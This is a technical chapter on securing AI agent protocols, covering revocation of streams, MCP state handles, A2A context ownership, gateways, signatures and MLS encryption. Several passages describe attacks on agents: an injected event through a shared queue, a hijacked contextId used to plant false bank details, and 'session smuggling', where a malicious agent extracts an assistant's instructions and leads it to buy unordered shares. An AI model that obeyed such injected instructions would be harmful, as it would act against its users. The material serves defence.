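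A permission prompt is also of little use in an agent's browser, because no one is watching the screen. The developer has to decide in advance whether pages may contact local addresses, and should nearly always forbid it if the agent reads the open web. The developer can enforce this with a firewall rule inside the agent's container, which also covers WebSockets in browsers that don't yet ask permission for them.

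## Long-lived streams and conversation state

At 9:00 the employee opens the purchasing dashboard and leaves it running. At 9:10 an administrator moves the employee to another department and withdraws permission to see or approve purchases. What happens next depends on three things, all of which engineers tend to call "the session":

- A connection is an open socket between two programs, such as the dashboard's WebSocket. It lasts until one side closes it or the network fails.
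- A session is memory that a server keeps about one client, such as "employee 417, may approve up to 5,000 euros". It lasts until the server deletes it.
- A conversation context is the text that a model has received so far, including instructions, documents and earlier answers. It lasts as long as a program keeps adding it to the model's prompt.

A stream or a conversation can outlive the permission under which it began. A WebSocket goes on delivering updates until the server closes it. If the server copied the employee's spending limit into memory at login, it may still accept approvals after a reconnection. The purchasing agent's context may contain the employee's instruction to pay this supplier's bills without asking, and that instruction can still influence the model the next day, after the administrator has closed every socket and deleted every session. A program should therefore not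 treat anything in the context as proof of permission. Before every transfer, the payments server has to look up the current permission in a system that the model cannot edit.

### A two-hour stream with a five-minute token

The dashboard's token is valid for five minutes, and the browser presents it once, in the request that opens the stream at 9:00. A server that checks credentials only at the start doesn't detect that the token expires at 9:05 or that the administrator removes the employee's permission at 9:10. The employee can keep reading updates until the tab closes at 11:00, 110 minutes after losing permission. The token's short lifetime doesn't limit this access because the client never has to present another token.

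Lotfi and colleagues list this gap as "SSE Post-Revocation Leakage" among the 11 flaws they identify in the A2A specification. They trace an attack and propose a repair for three of the other flaws but not for this one, though the specification's rules seem to support their claim. A2A requires a server to authenticate every request, and a stream is one request however long it lasts. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* requires the agent to close a stream when its task ends, but a client's loss of permission doesn't end the task.

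Other rules in the release candidate widen the gap. Several streams can follow the same task, and closing one must leave the rest open, so an operator who withdraws a customer's access has to find all of that customer's streams. A task waiting for input or approval has not ended, so its stream can stay open indefinitely if nobody answers. Lotfi and colleagues list the missing timeout for paused tasks as a separate flaw. A webhook doesn't need an open connection, and its registration must last until someone deletes it or the task completes. An invoice agent may therefore keep posting updates to a former customer unless its operator also deletes the registration.

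### Cutting off a stream

A server can limit the lifetime of each stream, check the permission again at intervals, or close the stream when it learns of a revocation. For the dashboard's stream, the options compare as follows:

| Measure | Longest delay after revocation | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check at the start only | Until the stream ends, here 110 minutes | None | It fails by design |
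| Maximum lifetime of 30 minutes | 30 minutes, or 35 if the client reconnects with a token issued just before the revocation | A reconnection every half hour | The server resumes the stream without asking for a credential |
| Close when the token expires | 5 minutes | A new token every 5 minutes | The authorisation server renews tokens without checking the permission |
| Check again every minute | 1 minute | One lookup per stream per minute | The lookup returns an old answer from a cache |
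| Close on notice of revocation | Usually seconds | A system that notifies every server | The notice gets lost |

The repeated check has to look up the current permission, because verifying the token's signature again proves only that the issuer once signed it. The added load is modest. Checking 10,000 open streams once a minute takes about 167 lookups a second.

Closing streams on notice is the fastest option but the least reliable on its own, because a server that misses the notice will keep the stream open. A sensible design closes streams on notice and checks every minute as a backup. Client messages need stricter treatment. Employees send few approvals, so the dashboard's server can check the permission each time "approve" arrives.

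How a client renews its credential depends on the channel. On a WebSocket, it can send a fresh token as an ordinary message. An SSE stream carries nothing from client to server, and a gRPC client sends its metadata only at the start of a call, so on those channels the client normally has to open a new stream.

### What revocation has to reach

*A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works* (Lane, 2026) summarises an essay by Michał Piszczek that divides revocation into four jobs: recording the decision, distributing it over a network, enforcing it at each server on the next use, and stopping work already in progress. An administrator's screen typically confirms only that the system recorded the decision. OAuth's revocation endpoint returns the same success code even for a token that never existed, so that code is weak evidence that anything has stopped.

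Piszczek proposes measuring "revocation completion time", the time from the decision to revoke until the last route covered by the policy stops accepting the old authority. His example target is five seconds for 99% of revocations that affect privileged writes. The operator has to list the routes, because a figure that leaves out open WebSockets or queued jobs may understate how long revocation takes. To measure it, a tester issues a credential, uses it on every route, revokes it, and keeps sending requests until each route refuses. The tester then repeats the test with a delayed message system or a restarted server.

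Delay does more harm when an agent holds the credential. In thirty seconds a person might take two or three meaningful actions, while an agent can make hundreds of tool calls. Piszczek estimates exposure by multiplying the delay by the rate of accepted actions and their average irreversible impact. At 100 actions a second, a fifteen-minute token allows 90,000 actions. That rate is more realistic for a fleet of sub-agents than for one agent that waits for a model between calls. But even at one action every two seconds, a 110-minute gap would allow 3,300. The average can also hide a single ruinous transfer, so a payments company should probably base its target for the delay on the largest payment a caller can make.

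By then, the purchasing agent may have used the revoked credential to obtain others. It could have exchanged its token for a delegated one, started a task at the supplier and registered a webhook. *The Revocation Horizon*, a May 2026 proposal by Saurabh Deochake, would make a delegated credential work only while its parent keeps issuing signed "heartbeats". A server checks these with a stored public key and its own clock, without contacting a central authority. If the manufacturer shut down the purchasing agent, every credential delegated from it would lapse. But the server would have to keep checking for heartbeats while a stream is open, or the stream would stay open after the credential lapsed.

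A2A also doesn't define when an approval given during a task ends. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that A2A's working draft deliberately leaves the approval's scope, validity and revocation to the agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an extension. The draft does forbid assuming that a credential obtained for one step covers later messages on the same task. Before anyone gives an approval, the manufacturer and the supplier therefore have to agree when it will end. AGNTCY's own service evaluates its policy at each tool call, so a policy change can take effect on the next call. An open stream that only delivers data makes no further calls, so it needs one of the measures above.

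### From MCP sessions to state handles

Until July 2026, MCP had its own sessions. A client first sent an `initialize` request, and the server could return an identifier that the client then included in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header of later requests. If the server treated this identifier as proof of identity, an attacker who obtained it could send it in their own request and act as the victim, which is the usual form of session hijacking.

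Model Context Protocol guidance for the earlier revision also describes a way to use a stolen identifier for prompt injection, when several servers share a message queue:

1. The invoice agent connects to server A and receives a session identifier.
2. The attacker obtains the identifier and sends a malicious event with it to server B.
3. Server B puts the event in the shared queue under that identifier.
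4. Server A collects the event and sends it to the invoice agent on the agent's own stream.
5. The agent's model reads the text and may act on it.

The attacker could also exploit resumable streams by starting a request under the victim's session and terminating it before the response arrived. The victim's client might then receive that response when it resumed its stream.

The July revision removed the opening handshake, the header and the session, mainly to make scaling easier. A session tied a client to the machine that issued it unless all the machines shared a store. Now each request carries what the server needs to process it, so an ordinary load balancer can send it to any machine.

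Many tools still need to keep state between calls. For example, a server that builds up a batch of bills must identify which batch the next call belongs to. It creates a state handle, such as `batch_id`, and returns it in a tool's result, and the model passes it back as an argument. According to the Model Context Protocol, this is often more powerful than a hidden session, because the model can reason about a handle and carry it from one tool to another. But Backslash Security points out that the handle, unlike the session identifier, appears in the conversation. An injected instruction could cause the model to copy it into an email.

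The redesign therefore ends the hijacking of protocol sessions but, as Akamai puts it, leaves developers to build the security boundaries. They must decide how to generate handles, when handles expire and who may use them. A server that still accepts the older revision must also protect session identifiers.

### Guessing a handle

A handle should be too long to guess. One with 32 random bits has about 4.3 billion possible values, so if a million handles are live at once, about one guess in 4,300 will match one that points to somebody's state.

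| Random bits | Average guesses to hit one of a million live handles | Time at 1,000 guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4,295 | About 4 seconds |
| 64 | 18 trillion | About 585 years |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10³² | About 10²² years |

Rate limits offer limited protection because an attacker can use many accounts. If a server allows each account ten wrong handles a minute, an attacker with one account would guess a valid 32-bit handle every seven hours, but an attacker with 100 accounts would need only about four minutes. Using 128 bits from a secure random number generator is easier. The bits have to be unpredictable because if a long handle contains a counter, anyone who owns number 5,001 can try 5,002.

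### Tying a handle to its owner

Even a perfect random handle can leak through a log, a screenshot or the model's own output. Model Context Protocol forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication, and recommends storing state under a combined key:

```
<user ID from the verified token>:<handle>
```

If another customer presents the manufacturer's `batch_id`, the server looks it up under that customer's own ID and finds nothing. The client must not supply the user ID, because an attacker could then send both parts of the key.

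The combined key also protects against the reverse attack. An attacker could hide the handle of their own batch in a document, so that the manufacturer's agent adds confidential bills to that batch and the attacker can read them. The server rejects the attacker's handle when the manufacturer presents it.

The key is only as precise as the identity in the token. If the invoice agent calls the payments server with a token that identifies only the supplier, all of the supplier's customers share one user ID, and a handle created for the manufacturer would also work in a task for one of its competitors. The key needs to include the buyer's identity too, which is another reason to carry that identity across hops by token exchange.

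Strict ownership limits the flexibility that MCP's developers praise in handles. An agent that delegates part of a job to an agent with a different identity can't just pass on the handle. The server has to let the owner explicitly grant access and later revoke it.

### State that the client carries

A server can avoid storing state by giving it to the client. When an MCP server returns a question instead of a final result, it may attach a `requestState` value. The client sends the value back with its answer, so any machine can continue the work.

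The release candidate's example asks the user "Delete 3 files?". Its `requestState` looks like random text, but it is ordinary Base64 and decodes to:

```
{"step": 1, "files": ["a", "b", "c"]}
```

A client could change the list, encode it again and return it with the user's "yes". A server that deleted whatever files the list named could then delete files the user had not approved. If a payments server stored the amount this way, a dishonest invoice agent could get approval for 4,200 euros and then return a state that specified 4,900.

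The server can detect changes to the state by attaching an HMAC computed with a key that the client doesn't have. The HMAC should cover the state, the caller's identity, the tool and its arguments, and an expiry time, so that nobody can reuse a valid value for another user or call. It doesn't hide the state, which needs encryption if it is confidential. A client can also return the same valid state twice, so the payments server must record that it has paid the bill. The parts of a system that move money therefore can't be entirely stateless.

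### Writing into another client's conversation

A2A groups related messages and tasks under a `contextId`. An agent may use this identifier to find the earlier conversation and include it in the model's prompt. Lotfi and colleagues found that the specification gives a context no owner, and they describe an attack that needs only a valid account and someone else's identifier. Suppose a rival of the manufacturer buys from the same supplier:

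1. The manufacturer's purchasing agent discusses prices and discounts with the invoice agent in one context.
2. The rival's agent logs in with its own credential and sends a message with that context's `contextId` and no task identifier.
3. The invoice agent checks that the context and task identifiers don't conflict. With no task identifier in the message, they can't, so it starts a new task in the manufacturer's context.
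4. The model answers the rival using the manufacturer's history, and the rival's message becomes part of that history.

The rival may learn the manufacturer's discounts. It can also leave false information, such as new bank details, for the model to read when the manufacturer next asks about a bill.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server bind each context to the authenticated client that created it. The server would reject a message from anyone else before accessing the stored conversation, and the owner could authorise other participants. As with their other two proposals, adding the rule removed the attack in a formal model.

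It is debatable whether the specification already forbids this. It requires authorisation checks on every operation, including those that access "tasks and other resources", and a context could reasonably count as a resource. But it also leaves each agent to define its own authorisation model, and A2A's maintainers don't read it as requiring one owner per context. In March 2026, amit-raut proposed an optional ownership check for the Python SDK in *SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*. A maintainer replied that authorisation for a context is "entirely up to the agent developer". Another explained that the SDK enforces ownership of tasks, which it stores, but only passes the `contextId` to the developer's code. He also corrected some of the project's samples, which had handled contexts badly.

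The maintainers have a point, because some conversations legitimately have several participants and an SDK cannot determine the right policy. But a developer who copies a simple example may never learn that they had a policy to choose. The Java SDK has since added a hook for per-user authorisation, according to WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026), but this too concerns tasks.

Developers who write their own check have to avoid two problems. The proposed Python code recorded the first caller to use a `contextId` as its owner, but kept the record in memory. An automated reviewer pointed out that a restart would erase the record, so an attacker who called first afterward could become the owner. A2A also lets an agent accept identifiers chosen by the client, and an attacker could claim a predictable one, such as `invoice-P-118`, before the real customer does. Generating the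 identifier on the server and storing its owner in the same database as the conversation avoids both problems.

System design can limit the damage further. According to MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, each broker in its networks creates its own `contextId` for the requests it receives, so an identifier leaked from one hop doesn't give access to the conversation at the next. A team at Microsoft put the relevant history in each message to agents that keep no state. Such an agent has no stored conversation for an outsider to access, but every message reveals some history to the agent that receives it, and that agent has to trust the caller's account of what happened earlier.

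### Instructions from the agent at the other end

An ownership check doesn't help when the attacker is a legitimate participant. In agent session smuggling, a client agent connects to the intended remote agent, which slips extra instructions into the exchange before returning the expected answer. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described the technique in October 2025.

Its researchers built a financial assistant that delegated market research to a malicious research assistant, and gave two demonstrations:

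- The user asked for news about the AI market. The research assistant responded with a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions, and the financial assistant's answers gave away its system instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. The research assistant then delivered the news.
- The research assistant sent additional "processing requirements" along with its work. The financial assistant followed them, called its `buy_stock` tool and bought ten shares that the user had not ordered.

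The extra turns were visible in the developers' interface, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the news summary. Unit 42 reports no success rate and had not seen the attack in real use. Its demonstrations show that the attack can work, but not how often it would succeed against current models.

Unit 42 does not consider this a flaw in A2A, since a remote agent often has good reason to ask a question. The contrast it draws with MCP seems too strong. It argues that MCP is less exposed because MCP servers usually keep no history and don't run models, but the owner of a malicious server can put a model behind it, and handles let the server remember earlier calls. MCP now allows a server to question the client only while processing one of the client's requests. This prevents prompts when no request is in progress, but it doesn't stop a smuggled question, which arrives during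 a request.

Unit 42 thinks the most effective defence is to have the user confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model cannot influence, such as a fixed part of the interface or a phone notification. It also suggests "context grounding", in which the client compares each instruction with the original request and ends the exchange if the instruction strays too far from it. This would probably catch an instruction to buy stock during a news summary. It looks weaker against the clarifying questions, because asking which companies the user owns shares in is a plausible step in preparing market news. Signed Agent Cards keep out impostors, but they don't stop a trusted agent that has turned malicious.

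The client's developer can also limit what an attacker could steal. When the supplier's agent asks a question, the purchasing agent could answer through a separate model call that receives only the order and the bill and has no payment tools. A persuasive question couldn't make that model reveal the employee's other conversations, because the model wouldn't have them.

### Voice and other real-time streams

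Many real-time agents send audio over WebSocket or WebRTC, a browser technology for live audio and video. If the employee speaks to the purchasing agent from a web page, connecting the browser directly to the model's provider is fastest. The page can't contain the manufacturer's API key, because any visitor could copy it. Instead, the manufacturer's server checks the employee's login, asks the provider for a short-lived client token and gives it to the page.

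A client token's expiry time may limit when a client can start a session or how long it can use one. In OpenAI's Realtime API, as documented in 2025, it limited only when a client could start a session, and a session already in progress could continue afterwards. Google's Live API had a separate setting for each limit. By default, a client had one minute to start a session and thirty minutes to send messages on it. Providers often revise such defaults, so a developer needs to check both what the expiry time currently limits and how long it is.

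A direct connection makes revocation harder, because the manufacturer's server is not on the path and can't close the socket. The server must either have a way to tell the provider to end the connection or relay the audio itself, which adds delay and expense. Either way, the manufacturer should run the agent's tools on its own server and check the employee's permission at each call. The conversation may then continue for a few minutes after a revocation, but the employee can't use it to approve a payment. Where the provider allows it, the token should also lock the model's instructions and tools, since a user can alter anything that runs in the page.

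Providers limit sessions mainly because of cost and the amount of conversation a model can process. In 2025, OpenAI ended a session after 60 minutes. Google closed each connection after about ten minutes, but warned the client first and provided a handle for resuming the session. Such limits also limit security exposure, but only if the client needs a fresh credential to resume. Like any other state handle, the resumption handle needs to be tied to an owner.

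After a connection fails, the client may not know whether its last message arrived. If the failure comes just after the employee says "approve", the client may send the approval again. A2A allows agents to recognise duplicates by their `messageId` but doesn't require it, so a retry could start a second task. Even then, the payments server's record of paid bills stops a second payment. Missed updates are easier to handle, because A2A's "subscribe to task" operation begins by sending the task's current state. Clients should also wait a random time before reconnecting, or thousands of them may reconnect in the same second after a server restarts.

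A client that stays connected but reads slowly can exhaust the server's memory. Uncompressed speech at 24,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample takes 48,000 bytes a second. If a client stops reading and the server buffers ten minutes of speech for it, the buffer takes 28.8 megabytes, and 1,000 such clients would take 28.8 gigabytes. An attacker can do this using almost no resources of their own.

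The server therefore needs a fixed limit on unsent data for each connection, and a rule for what to do when a client reaches it. The server can safely discard old audio, but it can't skip task updates for a slow reader, because A2A requires every stream on a task to receive the same events in the same order. It can instead close that stream and let the client subscribe again. It should also keep a separate queue for each stream, so that one stalled dashboard doesn't hold up the others.

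A malicious remote agent might also flood the purchasing agent with thousands of trivial status updates, and the purchasing agent pays for a model call each time it reads one. The purchasing agent's ordinary code can filter and combine updates before they reach the model, and drop the connection if they exceed a set rate.

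## Gateways, service meshes and end-to-end protection

If each agent enforced its own token checks, rate limits and stream limits, a company with fifty agents would have to write them fifty times. Companies therefore often move this work into intermediaries, which are programs that receive a message, apply rules to it and pass it on. Most rules require the intermediary to read the message, and a program that can read a message in transit can usually change it too.

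With hop-by-hop protection, each connection has its own encryption, and an intermediary decrypts each message and encrypts it again for the next connection. TLS works this way, and *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) points out that even the path from a client to a single application may contain several TLS connections. End-to-end protection runs from the program that writes a message to the program that acts on it. It can hide the message from intermediaries, reveal any alteration, or do both.

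### Where TLS ends in the purchase

Suppose the payments company hires a content delivery network (CDN), a firm that receives and forwards web traffic for its customers. The manufacturer sends its agents' outgoing requests through its own proxy.

| Program | Who runs it | Does TLS end here? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing proxy | Manufacturer | Only if it inspects traffic | Read and alter the order, or else see only its destination |
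| Invoice agent | Supplier | Yes | Read the order and write a new request |
| CDN | An outside firm | Yes | Read and alter the payment request |
| Gateway | Payments company | Yes | Read and alter the payment request |
| Payments server | Payments company | Yes | Act on the request |

The CDN has no part in the purchase, but an intruder there could change the payee or copy the invoice agent's bearer token. Keeping messages encrypted from the invoice agent through the CDN to the gateway's side would prevent this. Encrypting the order all the way from the purchasing agent to the payments server would not work here, because the invoice agent has to read it. A signed record of the employee's approval, such as a delegation token, can pass through the invoice agent unchanged.

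### What a service mesh does

A service mesh places a small proxy beside each of a company's services and manages all the proxies centrally. When the payments server calls the company's fraud checker, the call goes as follows:

1. The payments server sends an ordinary request, which the machine's network settings redirect to the proxy beside it.
2. That proxy opens a mutual TLS connection to the fraud checker's proxy, using a short-lived certificate that the mesh issued.
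3. The receiving proxy looks up the caller's name in a policy, such as "only the payments server may call `POST /score`".
4. If the policy allows the call, the proxy passes it to the fraud checker over a local connection.

With a service mesh, the developers of the two services write no TLS code and cannot forget to turn TLS on. A mesh could have supplied the certificate check that LeRobot's gRPC server lacked, if the server's port was reachable only through the proxy.

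A service mesh authenticates workloads, so two agents in one process share an identity. The mesh also usually doesn't extend beyond one company. Its operator can see which services call each other, but *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (Dangol, 2026) considers this a minor exposure because the operator already runs everything inside the mesh.

### What an agent gateway adds

An agent gateway sits in front of tools, models or other agents and applies rules specific to them. For a `pay_invoice` call, the payments company's gateway can check the token's signature, audience and expiry time, decide whether this caller may use this tool, count the caller's recent requests, and log the call. According to Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026), the July revision of MCP turns the gateway into "a policy enforcement point instead of a proxy", because the tool's name now appears in a header.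 This is true only if the server behind the gateway rejects requests whose headers and body don't match.

Neither a mesh nor a gateway can check whether a permitted call serves the principal's purpose. Both would allow the payment to the false bank details in the scanned delivery note. A gateway could enforce the list of approved payees, but somebody has to keep that list correct.

Harm can also come from a sequence of calls that are each permitted. For example, an agent might read a confidential contract with one call and copy its text into the "note" field of a currency tool with another. Adversa AI describes a research system called ChainWatch that looks for such sequences using a statistical model of six attack stages. Such detection produces a probability, so an operator still has to decide how many missed attacks to accept to avoid blocking legitimate work.

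### One gateway with everyone's keys

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that programs use to reach paid models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. A company that runs LiteLLM stores its provider keys in the gateway's database and gives each agent a "virtual key" that works only at the gateway. If an agent leaks its virtual key, the company can cancel it without replacing any others. But anyone who gets into the database may obtain all the provider keys.

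A flaw in the code that checked virtual keys made this possible. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-42208*, LiteLLM inserted the key that a caller supplied into the text of a database query instead of passing it separately. Someone without a valid key could therefore run their own query on the database. Dholakia and Jaffer, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, list versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected and 1.83.7 as the first fixed version in *Security Update*. They say the practical impact depends on the configuration, while a specialist quoted by SC Media warns that the default configuration was vulnerable.

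Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports that Sysdig saw the first attack 36 hours after the advisory entered GitHub's global database. LiteLLM had published the advisory on its own project page nearly four days before it entered the database, so the attacker may have had more than five days to prepare. The attacker immediately targeted the three tables that held virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's settings. Clark saw no sign that the attacker later used any stolen key, so only an attempted theft is confirmed.

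Clark advises operators to keep such gateways off the public internet and to replace every key that an exposed gateway held. Operators can also limit what an intruder gains by storing short-lived tokens instead of permanent keys and by using separate gateways for payments and web searches.

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) instead proposes placing checks beside each tool, data source, prompt and stored context, where code verifies a signature and a policy before anything runs. A policy can require signed proof of an earlier step, so a payments tool could run only with proof of the employee's approval. Rajagopalan and Rao report that the design stopped every attack in their own 174 test cases without blocking legitimate work. The design still relies on a trusted central registry and policy store. A missing policy adds no restrictions, so an operator needs a base policy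 that denies anything not explicitly allowed.

### The NSA's advice

NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued in May, recommends several protections at the network level:

- Send outgoing connections through a filtering proxy that permits only specific addresses and methods.
- Sign sensitive messages, and include an expiry time and data that reveals a repeated message.
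- Log every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved.
- Inspect each tool's output before passing it to the next tool.
- Scan the company's own network for MCP servers that lack authentication or that nobody approved.

Attackers are already looking for MCP servers, model endpoints and agent settings. The SANS Internet Storm Center found about 200 requests of this kind from 49 addresses in two weeks of one web host's logs, according to Adversa AI.

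The NSA wrote its guidance before the July revision, so its remarks on MCP's session identifiers no longer apply to servers that accept only the new version. Its network advice is less dated. The agency warns that proxies built to understand MCP are still immature and calls for caution when they handle sensitive data. Following its logging advice also requires care, because exact parameters can include account numbers and passwords. An operator should encrypt or remove those fields and restrict who can read the rest.

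### Signing the request

The NSA suggests putting signatures inside MCP's JSON messages. HTTP Message Signatures, the standard by Backman and colleagues published as RFC 9421, instead sign chosen parts of an HTTP request and put the result in its headers. The invoice agent might send this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.example
Authorization: Bearer <token>
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: pay_invoice
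Content-Digest: sha-256=:<hash of the body>:
Signature-Input: pay=("@method" "@target-uri" "authorization"
    "mcp-method" "mcp-name" "content-digest");
    created=<now>;expires=<one minute from now>;
    nonce="<random value>";keyid="invoice-agent-1"
Signature: pay=:<signature>:
```

`Signature-Input` lists the parts that the signature covers. To verify the request, the payments server does the following:

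1. It checks that the list includes every part it requires and that the key belongs to the invoice agent.
2. It hashes the body and compares the result with `Content-Digest`.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and verifies the signature.
4. It checks the expiry time and confirms that it has not seen the `nonce` before.

The CDN can still read this request, but it can no longer change the amount without causing verification to fail. The server has to compare the body with the signed digest, because the signature covers only the hash. If it skipped this check, it would accept a changed body sent with the original hash. Together, the signature and digest check protect the body, which DPoP proofs do not cover.

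Intermediaries often make legitimate changes to HTTP requests, such as reordering headers, converting between HTTP versions and adding headers of their own. The standard defines how to rebuild the signed text so that these changes don't invalidate the signature. But a gateway that parses the JSON and writes it out again with different spacing will break the digest, so the operator has to configure gateways to leave signed bodies unchanged.

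Anything outside the list can still be altered, and a signature that covers nothing would be valid on any request. Backman and colleagues also advise developers to test with invalid signatures, because a server that has stopped checking signatures will still accept valid ones. A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Re: Binding HTTP signatures (RFC 9421) to TLS* objects more broadly that signing a reconstructed version of a message gives developers more room for exploitable mistakes than signing its exact bytes, as years of flaws in XML signatures showed. This risk is a good reason to use an established library.

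WebSocket messages sent after the handshake have no HTTP headers to hold the signature, so each message needs a signature inside it, as the NSA proposes.

### Repeated messages and repeated payments

An intruder at the CDN could record the signed request and replay it. As with DPoP proofs, the expiry time and the server's record of past nonces limit such replays, and the server can also choose the nonce itself.

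A nonce identifies a message, not a payment, so if the invoice agent signs a retry with a new nonce, the retry will also pass the nonce check. The NSA notes that MCP does not ensure that repeating an operation leaves the result unchanged, so the payments server still needs its record of paid bills.

### Group encryption with MLS and SLIM

Signatures leave the message readable. To hide it from intermediaries, developers can use Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a standard for agreeing on encryption keys within a group. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* (Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues) lists protection against eavesdropping, tampering and forgery among the protocol's aims. MLS also limits the damage from stolen keys. Forward secrecy prevents a thief who steals today's keys from reading earlier messages, and post-compromise security cuts off the thief's access to later messages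 after the group changes its keys. MLS arranges the members in a tree, so a member of a large group can refresh the shared key without contacting each of the others separately.

SLIM (Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging), developed by the AGNTCY project, applies MLS to agents. It addresses an agent by a name such as `agntcy/demo/weather_agent` instead of a host and port. Messages are routed by these names through nodes that AGNTCY (2026) describes as lightweight brokers. Each agent connects outward to a node, so it doesn't have to open a port to the internet. *An Overview of Messaging Systems and Their Applicability to Agentic AI* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026) explains that SLIM uses two layers of encryption. TLS protects each connection, and MLS protects the content from one agent to the other. A node that removes the TLS layer can read only the channel's name, because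 the content is still encrypted with MLS.

AGNTCY's *A2A over SLIM* documents an experimental A2A binding called SLIMRPC. It uses the same Protocol Buffers definitions as A2A's gRPC binding, and an agent can list it in its agent card alongside the three standard bindings. SLIMRPC also lets one agent send a request to a group.

*Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Sardara and Betts, 2026), the November draft specification, describes MLS encryption as optional, although AGNTCY promised it "out of the box" in its March announcement. An operator should confirm that the encryption is on before trusting an outside firm's nodes.

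Muscariello and colleagues, all Cisco employees comparing their own design with its rivals, also claim that an operator can immediately eject a malicious agent by revoking its OAuth token. Revocation can stop honest nodes from serving the agent, but the agent still holds the group's current keys and could read messages that a dishonest node passed to it. The remaining members also need to remove it from the MLS group.

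MLS relies on a service to authenticate each member's key. In the same architecture document, Beurdouche (2025) warns that deployment choices affect MLS's security guarantees if an attacker takes over that service or the message delivery service. If one firm runs both services for the manufacturer and the supplier, it might be able to add its own member to the group under a false name.

A broader rival proposal, *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026), would add lasting evidence of what each agent asserted and machine-readable limits on how a recipient may use data. This evidence would help in a dispute over a bill. The limits would work only if the recipient's software obeys them, because a dishonest supplier can copy whatever it decrypts.

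### What a relay can do without reading

If the purchasing agent and invoice agent communicate through an outside firm's SLIM node with MLS turned on, the node cannot read or forge their messages, but it can still drop or delay them.

| What the node does | Possible effect | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the employee's "stop" | The payment goes ahead | Acknowledgements, and a final check with the employee's system before paying |
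| Holds back an approval for a day | The supplier acts on an outdated decision | An expiry time inside the encrypted message |
| Blocks one customer | That customer's orders fail | A second route through another firm |
| Records names, times and sizes | The firm learns who trades with whom | Padding and changing names |

The payments server should treat a missing reply as a refusal. If it pays unless somebody objects, a relay can cause a payment by dropping the objection.

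### What traffic patterns reveal

On an encrypted connection, an observer can still see each message's sender, recipient, time, length and direction. Dangol tested how much this reveals about a job in progress. The main test used A2A's official sample agents, running on OpenAI and Gemini models. Three different combinations of these agents carried out each of nine kinds of job. A classifier then had to identify the kind of job from the traffic alone.

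Across 270 jobs, the classifier was right 67% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Its accuracy was 37% after seeing the first three-tenths of a job and reached 67% after four-tenths. But when Dangol tested it on combinations of agents absent from its training data, accuracy fell to 18%. The classifier recognised routines it had seen before but could not work out the purpose of a new one. Monthly bill payments are routine, so the manufacturer would still have reason to worry.

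Agent traffic was no more revealing than other software traffic. On the same features, Dangol's method identified 92% of calls between ordinary internal services and 66% of agent jobs. Agent traffic differs because agents from different companies communicate across networks that outsiders run, and an outsider's program could act on a prediction before the job ends.

To measure the value of acting, Dangol let an observer pick a fixed number of jobs to interfere with and compared its choices with random and perfect ones:

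```
capture ratio = (observer's hits - random hits)
                / (perfect hits - random hits)
```

An observer that had seen whole jobs scored 0.63. With nine equally common kinds of job and 30 picks, that score means about 20 correct picks, compared with about three by random choice. When it had seen only the first fifth of each job, it scored 0.41, or about 14 correct picks.

Dangol also staged live races in which an observer predicted a job's next action and tried to act first. The observer won essentially every high-value round in three scenarios. The test agents produced different traffic for different jobs by design, and the contested resource went to whoever asked first, so the races show that the attack can work but don't measure how often it would succeed.

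Some providers are already well placed to observe this traffic. Dangol found that three providers hosted or fronted 75% of the 1,424 remote endpoints in the public MCP registry. A provider that terminates TLS for its customers can read their messages, so it has to rely on traffic patterns only after those customers adopt end-to-end encryption.

### The cost of hiding the pattern

Dangol's remedy combines identifiers that change with every interaction, messages of one fixed size at fixed intervals, and private lookups of other agents. With the sample agents, changing identifiers alone left the classifier at six times chance, and regular sizes and timing left it at about four times. Together they reduced it to guessing. A harder test used constructed jobs, timings from a real A2A connection and a classifier trained on the protected traffic:

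| Protection | Classifier's accuracy (chance is 17%) | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1× |
| Rounding sizes up to a few standard lengths | 99% | 1.5× |
| Changing identifiers, fixed sizes and fixed timing | 37% | 4.9× |
| The same, with constant dummy traffic | 17% | 16.2× |

Sending five times the data adds little burden for a payment request of a few kilobytes, but would probably be too much for a voice call. General anonymity networks did worse in a related test. Tor made jobs take 22 times as long and still left accuracy at 98%, because it hides the route but leaves message sizes and timing largely intact. Protection also works poorly until nearly all of the agents' operators adopt it. With half taking part, accuracy was still 91%.

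SLIM does not solve this problem because its names persist and often describe what an agent does. Dangol argues that hiding the names would also mean using anonymous tokens instead of logins that identify the caller. For payments, that seems stricter than necessary, because the invoice agent could put its identity inside the encrypted message, where the payments server can read it but the relay cannot.

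### Inspection or encryption

A gateway must be able to read messages to do much of what the NSA recommends. The manufacturer may want to stop an agent from sending a confidential contract to a supplier, search incoming text for injected instructions, and keep a record that investigators can use. If its agents encrypt their messages end to end, its gateway can check only addresses, message sizes and any headers left unencrypted. Leaving a header such as `Mcp-Name` unencrypted would let the gateway apply its tool rules, but would also expose the tool's name to every relay.

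The argument for encryption is that each readable copy of a message gives attackers another place to steal it. A company can vet its own gateway, but it has little control over a CDN or a partner's relay, and the attack on LiteLLM shows that attackers look for the program that holds the most secrets. Signatures avoid the conflict because they protect a message from alteration while leaving it readable, but they can't keep a confidential contract secret.

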